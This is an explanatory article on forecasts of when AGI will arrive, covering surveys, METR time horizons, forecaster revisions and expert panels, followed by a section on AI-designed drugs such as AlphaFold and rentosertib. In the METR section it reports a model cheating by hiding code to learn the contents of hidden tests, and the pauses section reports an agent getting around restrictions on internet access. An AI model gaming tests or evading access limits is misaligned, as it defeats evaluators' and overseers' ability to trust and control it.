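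In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 2023 round "full of contradictions". AI Impacts itself lists inconsistent answers as the first of the survey's serious weaknesses, and notes that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. It defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to make decisions about AI whether or not good forecasts exist, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but because the answers are guesses, a five-year difference between rounds, such as the fall from 2047 to 2042, deserves less attention than it usually gets.

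The 2024 round has two further problems. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Those researchers see new systems months before anyone else, but they also have money and reputations invested in rapid progress. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey; by then, AI Impacts had held answers pointing to 2042 for more than a year.

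## How forecasts have moved since 2020

A large survey takes months to run and publish, but an individual forecaster can revise a date within hours. Since 2020, several forecasters have revised their dates repeatedly and kept a record of the changes. Most of their dates are far earlier than in 2020, although many forecasters moved theirs later during 2025 before moving them earlier again in 2026.

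### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft of *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* in 2020. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, she started from the computation needed to train such AI.

She first estimated the total number of operations needed for training with the methods of 2020. Her lowest comparison was with a human lifetime. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to mature, the total is 10²⁴. The highest was with evolution. She estimated that the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons had done about 10⁴¹ operations.

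Most of Cotra's other comparisons fell in between. Three assumed a neural network that did about as much computing per second as a brain, and used the known relationship between a network's size and the amount of training it needs. They differed in how long the network had to act before it got feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. Another used the size of the human genome as a guide to how much the machine had to learn. Cotra gave the three network comparisons a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution 10% each, and a human lifetime 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all these estimates were too low.

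Cotra then estimated when someone could afford this much training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it hit a ceiling. At these rates, the amount of training someone could afford grows tenfold about every 2.6 years. Getting from the lifetime estimate to the evolution estimate would then take at least 43 years, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each estimate. Her median was close to 2050.

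Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that we can learn almost nothing about how much computing an AI needs from how much biology used, because engineers may find a completely different method. Cotra could reply that her range was wide enough to allow for this, but a range that wide gives little support to any one date. The lifetime estimate has already proved too low for the methods available. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the lifetime estimate, and GPT-4 did not bring economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

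In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. AI had continued to improve with scale, and she now thought that training on short tasks might be enough. Part of the change also came from lowering the target to a machine that could automate AI research, which she thought would probably bring about the other effects soon afterwards.

### The revisions of 2023 to 2026

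Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks predictions made since about 2023 by fifteen forecasters, including the forecasting site Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. It defines this automation as the point when machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author admits that this definition only loosely fits some of the forecasters, who used their own.

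In FutureSearch's tracker, most forecasters who gave dates in both 2023 and early 2025 moved them earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch was an exception. During 2025, most who revised their dates moved them later, including Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date made it earlier. FutureSearch chose people who publish precise dates and update them, so the tracker covers a small and unusually engaged group.

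Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland have the fullest individual forecast records. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts and scenarios. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median forecasts they made up to January 2026. The April figures below follow from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

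| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. For example, Lifland worked out the 2070 figure from Kokotajlo's statement that human-level AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. Even so, Kokotajlo had made most of the change to his forecast by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Lifland changed his forecast later and over a longer period. In 2022 he explained that he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test.

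Both men moved their dates later in 2025 because AI improved less than they had thought possible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes the same disappointment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that by August 2025 a model might complete half of the programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was somewhat faster than in earlier years but brought no large jump. In a trial by METR that summer, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

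Newspapers exaggerated these revisions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, as the table shows. When Kokotajlo and Lifland published new medians, the Guardian and others compared them with 2027 rather than the old medians and reported a long delay, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

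By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had seen new models do better at programming than they expected. They revised their forecasts mainly by changing their dates for a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

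Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, shows a similar long-term change. Its main question about general AI is when a system will be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on examinations and programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a model car. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecast went from about 50 years away to about five in the years up to 2025. The median was 2031 in December 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, when about 1,900 people had contributed. An easier question, which leaves out the robot, had a median of August 2028. Forecasters choose to take part and nobody checks their expertise, but whoever writes a question has to define exactly what would count as the event happening.

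### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the revisions since 2025 rely on one measurement, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on programming and research tasks that take them anywhere from seconds to many hours. An AI model then attempts every task, usually several times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

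The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*), where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 0.86, which is roughly typical, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 12 minutes and 20% of those that take five hours. The 80% horizon, which some forecasters prefer, is therefore about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

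The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. A model may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
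| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January 2026, and a correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. That correction is small compared with the trend. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and most estimates made in 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months.

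METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It had few tasks that long, because paying skilled people to spend days on a test is expensive. When a model solves nearly every task, there are hardly any failures to fit the curve to, and two or three tasks can change the estimate by many hours.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial answers to find out what was in the hidden tests. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended so much on how METR counted these attempts to cheat that no single figure was meaningful.

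In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

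The new version also includes an attempt to measure judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI companies can train a model on programming and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. If research depends mostly on that kind of judgement, a longer horizon on checkable tasks is less progress towards automated research than the curve suggests.

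### From a time horizon to a date

Forecasting from time horizons requires an assumption about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Little evidence supports his estimate, and AI Futures Project conceded in August that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

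That month its forecasters added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the excess of this factor over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

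The date is sensitive to the first estimate. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this too low because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.2 and the same doubling time, the date would be about a year later. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4 in a survey that spring. Kokotajlo was encouraged that the three methods gave nearly the same date. The methods use different evidence, but the same people chose the uncertain numbers in each, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

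### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The next revision was the largest. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from expanding training runs faster, and attributed most of it to AI.

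Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system that a company would rather keep than the best human research team in the world, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

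They based this on METR's rough guess that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was, that guess implies that AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then extended the trend in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

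Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than a doubling in the speed of research labour. (She now works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) A model's ability depends on the size of the training run and the efficiency of the software. If training runs grow no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and AI does not supply more of those. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when people work faster.

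Anthropic's staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Cotra finds the agreement striking. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and an earlier METR trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge whether AI makes them faster.

Outsiders cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the cuts, saying that publishing the details could help competitors go faster. That may be a good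 reason for secrecy, but it means an important forecast depends on the judgement of a few people who saw the data.

Two other factors could explain some of the acceleration. Anthropic started behind its competitors, and a company catching up can improve faster than the field as a whole. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending explains much of the change. METR's finding about training runs only partly counters this, since companies also spend on staff and experiments.

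Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case against early dates. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their employees give it. Naam calculates that models at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the equivalent figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates would predict.

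Some of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while a company's own experts may do it ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four, and Naam's point about slow growth still stands. But neither company's figure measures how much AI helps. An engineer who corrects a model twice and finishes a day's work in an hour has saved most of a day, even though the model failed to do the task alone. AI could therefore speed up research considerably while still being unreliable by itself.

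Other close observers accepted the finding but not the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He had also been surprised that so many people were surprised. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% during 2026.

### The panel that says 2050

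The Forecasting Research Institute gets very different answers. It runs a standing panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel about AGI. To qualify as AGI, a system must be on the market and cost no more than five times as much as the people it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

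The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. By the experts' figures, AGI becomes as likely as not when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That happens in about 2057, about seven years later than if the panel were certain to agree this century. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

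### Why the dates are decades apart

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | None stated | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotics task | None stated | 2032 |
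| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | As above | As above | 2050 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. A company could automate AI research years before software can do the work of every lawyer, teacher and accountant, and the panel's event also requires its members to notice the change and agree that it has happened. AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI, 2042, falls between these forecasts.

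Definitions cannot explain the difference between the panel and the AI Futures Project, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland's AGI has to equal top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding as beating 90% of professionals. In the same spring, they expected it in about 2029 and 2033 respectively. The gap of 14 years or more with the panel comes mostly from differences between the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to speed up its own development, so that the last steps to AGI follow quickly, while many panel members expect each profession to bring new obstacles. The two work together and share a model and a definition, but their forecasts were still four years apart.

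Company leaders are the other group with early dates. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, gave five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 that autumn. The wait he predicted got shorter each time, which does not fit the suspicion that executives always keep AGI the same number of years away.

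He is still not impartial. He leads a company that would gain a great deal from the expectation, and he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention. Elon Musk's record is less encouraging. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years, and both deadlines have passed.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

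The superforecasters' record on AI is poor, so it doesn't settle whom to trust. In the summer and autumn of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students in the world. The experts in AI gave it an 8.6% chance. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

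Across the tournament's four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters, who were chosen for their general skill at forecasting, gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened. The experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

The institute's newer panel made the same kind of error. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts he had made as a member. He had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

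| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, panel experts | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

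The third row shows how quickly a forecast could go out of date. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a figure more than twice as high. The experts surveyed expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. If a model's 50% horizon is now a working week of 40 hours, and is still five times its 80% horizon as usual, then its 80% horizon is already about eight hours.

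The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not confirmed the solution, and doing so may take years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

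Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he forecast a rate between the old and the new, but the new rate continued. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but a score that keeps doubling at the same pace later rises from 20% to 40%.

Most of these questions concern benchmarks and revenue, where progress is easy to measure and companies have strong reasons to push, so the results do not show that all forecasts about AI are too slow. As Todd points out, forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now were right. His own estimate of $225 billion for the industry's leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027*, which many people thought absurdly fast, was only a little too fast overall. AI Futures Project estimated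 in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

The record gives reason to expect that the panel will revise its 2050 date. Its members have already changed their view of AI's importance. In 2025, 38% of the experts thought AI would most likely rank by 2040 as the "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. Nine months later, 53% of the same experts thought so. But experts who underestimate AI's test scores can still be right that the last tenth of each profession will take a long time.

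### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI has already arrived. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the language models of the day qualified, because they could deal with almost any topic in many languages and do tasks that nobody had trained them for. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose.

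The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar case in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that it is unfair to require a machine to be good at everything, since no person is. They also thought a machine could be generally intelligent without having a body or learning as people do.

Their opponents reply that the missing abilities are basic. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with a well-educated adult on ten broad, equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has named the same weakness. Models do not update their knowledge from new information, they lose track of long conversations, and they can solve a very hard problem and then make an elementary mistake.

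Both sides largely agree about what the machines can do, but disagree about whether "general" means a wide range of abilities or the absence of serious gaps. If it means a wide range of abilities, AGI arrived around 2023. The second meaning is closer to what Turing's successors were forecasting and to what an employer would need, and AGI in that sense has not arrived. METR's tests of judgement in November 2026 showed gaps that matter for research. Nobody on either side claims that a machine meets the panel's definition.

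### Pauses and slowdowns

The dates could also move later if people decide to slow development. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to jointly limit the pace of development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access.

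So far the effect on timelines looks small. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was less than eight weeks after the company announced the pause. A pause of that length should delay a forecast by two months at most, and by less if researchers keep improving their methods while the training computers are idle. An international agreement that lasted for years would have a much larger effect.

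Forecasters differ in how they account for possible government intervention, which makes their dates harder to compare. Until August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for it. Since then, they have forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. Their 2027 date therefore assumes no pause, although they recommended one when they published it.

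## AI-designed drugs and promises to end disease, 2018–2026

MYCIN and Watson were meant to help doctors choose among existing treatments. In the late 2010s AI researchers also began looking for new ones. Their first great success was predicting the shapes of proteins. Several company leaders have since predicted cures on a far larger scale than any drug has achieved. By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that is generally called AI-discovered, although it was reviewing one.

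### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, research groups have competed to predict shape from sequence in the CASP contest. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, then compare the predictions with the laboratory measurements.

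DeepMind won CASP in 2018 with the first version of AlphaFold, and by a much larger margin in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. CASP's main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts in the right place, averaged over tolerances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group.

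AlphaFold 2 starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If two amino acids have tended to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one makes a matching change in the other useful. DeepMind trained a neural network on well over 100,000 measured structures to combine these clues. The network predicts a position for each atom and gives a confidence score for each amino acid.

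By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, but some parts of these predictions are unreliable. AlphaFold produced confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. The program also tends to predict a single shape for each protein, although many proteins change shape as they work.

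AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most pills. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that researchers could now map how a candidate drug might bind to its target. In DeepMind's tests, the program placed about three-quarters of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their actual binding positions. In autumn 2024, Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

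### What the shape leaves open

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A chemist who knows the protein's shape can design a better molecule for it, but first has to know which of the body's roughly 20,000 kinds of protein to target. The shape doesn't show this, or whether the molecule will damage the liver or attach to other proteins. A drug that acts on its protein as intended will still fail if that protein matters little to the disease.

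A molecule that fits its target must also bind tightly enough to have an effect. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis founded within Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021, has built software to estimate how tightly molecules bind. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports the company's claim that the software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest protein–drug pairs, those least like its training data. The company also claims to predict binding strength better than established physics-based methods. Nobody outside the company has replicated these results. If the results hold up, chemists will waste less time making useless molecules, but they will still need biologists to identify targets and trials to find out whether patients benefit.

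### Promises to end disease

In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. He thought AI could one day help cure all disease. When the interviewer asked about the end of disease, he replied, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not."

That puts the end of disease at about 2035, some 65 years before the date Chan and Zuckerberg chose in 2016. Hassabis gave no probability for it and didn't say whether managing a disease would be enough, as it was in Chan and Zuckerberg's original wording.

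A month before the interview, Hassabis's company had described its mission as "one day" solving all disease, without a date. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment on 17 November 2026, he spoke of "tangible impact for patients" and again gave no date for ending disease. He seems more careful in company announcements than he was on television, though this isn't a retraction.

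Other leaders of technology companies made promises of the same kind that year.

| Who | Promise | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | Diseases "get cured at an unprecedented rate" | AI keeps progressing | None |
| Larry Ellison, Oracle, January 2025 | A personal cancer vaccine, made in about 48 hours | Doctors have sequenced the tumour's genes | None |
| Demis Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease | "Maybe", with the help of AI | About 2035 |
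| Sam Altman, September 2025 | AI works out how to cure cancer | "Maybe", with 10 gigawatts of computing | None |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, November 2025 | "Medical superintelligence", including expert diagnosis | None stated | Two to three years |

Altman and Ellison were speaking at the White House in January, at the launch of a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Altman's September remark also came in an argument for building more of them. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, and he did not explain why that much computing would be enough to cure cancer. (Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a more detailed case for rapid medical progress in a 2024 essay.)

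Most of these promises have no deadline, so nobody can ever show they were wrong. Suleyman's, which has a deadline of 2027 or 2028, is the easiest to check. It is mainly about diagnosis, which William Schwartz had expected computers to largely take over by 2000.

### Isomorphic's first human trial

Hassabis has also made a much smaller medical forecast, about when his company would first test a drug in people. At Davos in January 2025, he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. No trial had begun by then, and the company moved its target to the end of 2026.

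After May 2026, The Pharma Letter reported that several of Isomorphic's drug candidates were in the safety studies that regulators require before a human trial, and that nobody had yet taken any of them. In the November announcement, with six weeks of the year left, Hassabis said the company was still "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The company reported positive results from laboratory work on cancer and immune diseases, but it has not publicly named any drug candidates.

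A one-year delay is common in drug development and is weak evidence about the quality of the science. But it does make the ten-year forecast less likely to come true, because Isomorphic has taken five years to get close to its first trial and about nine remain until 2035. Investors are clearly not discouraged, since they have now put in $7.7 billion. Drug companies have been more cautious. Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million at the start of their partnership and agreed to pay up to $1.7 billion more, depending on results.

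### Rentosertib: an AI-chosen target

Other companies have got further. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has the strongest claim to being an AI-discovered drug. IPF gradually scars the lungs, for no known reason, and makes breathing harder. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't usually stop it.

Insilico used AI both to choose the protein and to design the molecule. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review of the field, describes how Insilico's researchers chose the protein. They trained models on genetic and other measurements from patients with lung fibrosis, and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. They used only data from before a cut-off date, to check whether the models picked out proteins that became interesting later. They then kept only candidates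 of a suitable type that a small molecule could probably block and that were new enough to patent. From this short list, they chose a protein called TNIK.

A second set of AI models generated molecules to block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to go from the search for a target to a molecule ready for safety testing. The molecule reduced scarring in animals, and 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a first safety trial.

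Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial, says nobody had linked TNIK with fibrosis before. But drug researchers already knew about the protein, and in 2016 a Japanese group had published a molecule that blocks it, as a possible treatment for bowel cancer. The software's contribution was to suggest that a known cancer target might matter in the lungs, and the filters people chose helped determine which proteins it could suggest.

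The first test in patients ran at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. It was a phase 2a trial, an early test mainly of whether a drug is safe and shows signs of working. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. They also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results.

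| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse events | Change in lung capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients | −20.3 ml |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients | – |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients | – |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients | +98.4 ml |

A rise in lung capacity is striking, because people with IPF typically lose about 200 ml a year without treatment. But the groups were tiny, and the 95% confidence intervals ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with an interval from just below zero to nearly 250 ml, so the drug may have had no effect. Insilico also tested three doses and emphasised the best result, and the best of three small groups will often look good by chance.

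The safety results are similarly uncertain. The researchers concluded that rentosertib was safe and well tolerated, and the overall rate of adverse events was similar in every group. But serious adverse events were more than twice as common at the highest dose, the one with the promising lung result, as on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", apart from some improvement in coughing at the highest dose.

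A larger trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* ("Drug discovered by AI enters phase 3 trial"). Patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and researchers will compare how fast the two groups lose lung capacity. All the centres are in China, although the researchers on the earlier trial had called for a trial with patients from around the world.

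Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial "under favorable conditions". The official trial registry lists October 2029 as the date for the main results, so approval looks more likely in 2030 than in 2029. Insilico began searching for a target in about 2019, so if everything goes well, AI will have helped to produce a treatment for one disease in about eleven years.

Insilico has also claimed that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements such as proteins in the blood. A lower reading doesn't show that a patient will live longer, and it may partly reflect changes in the lung disease.

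### Zasocitinib: better evidence, weaker claim to AI

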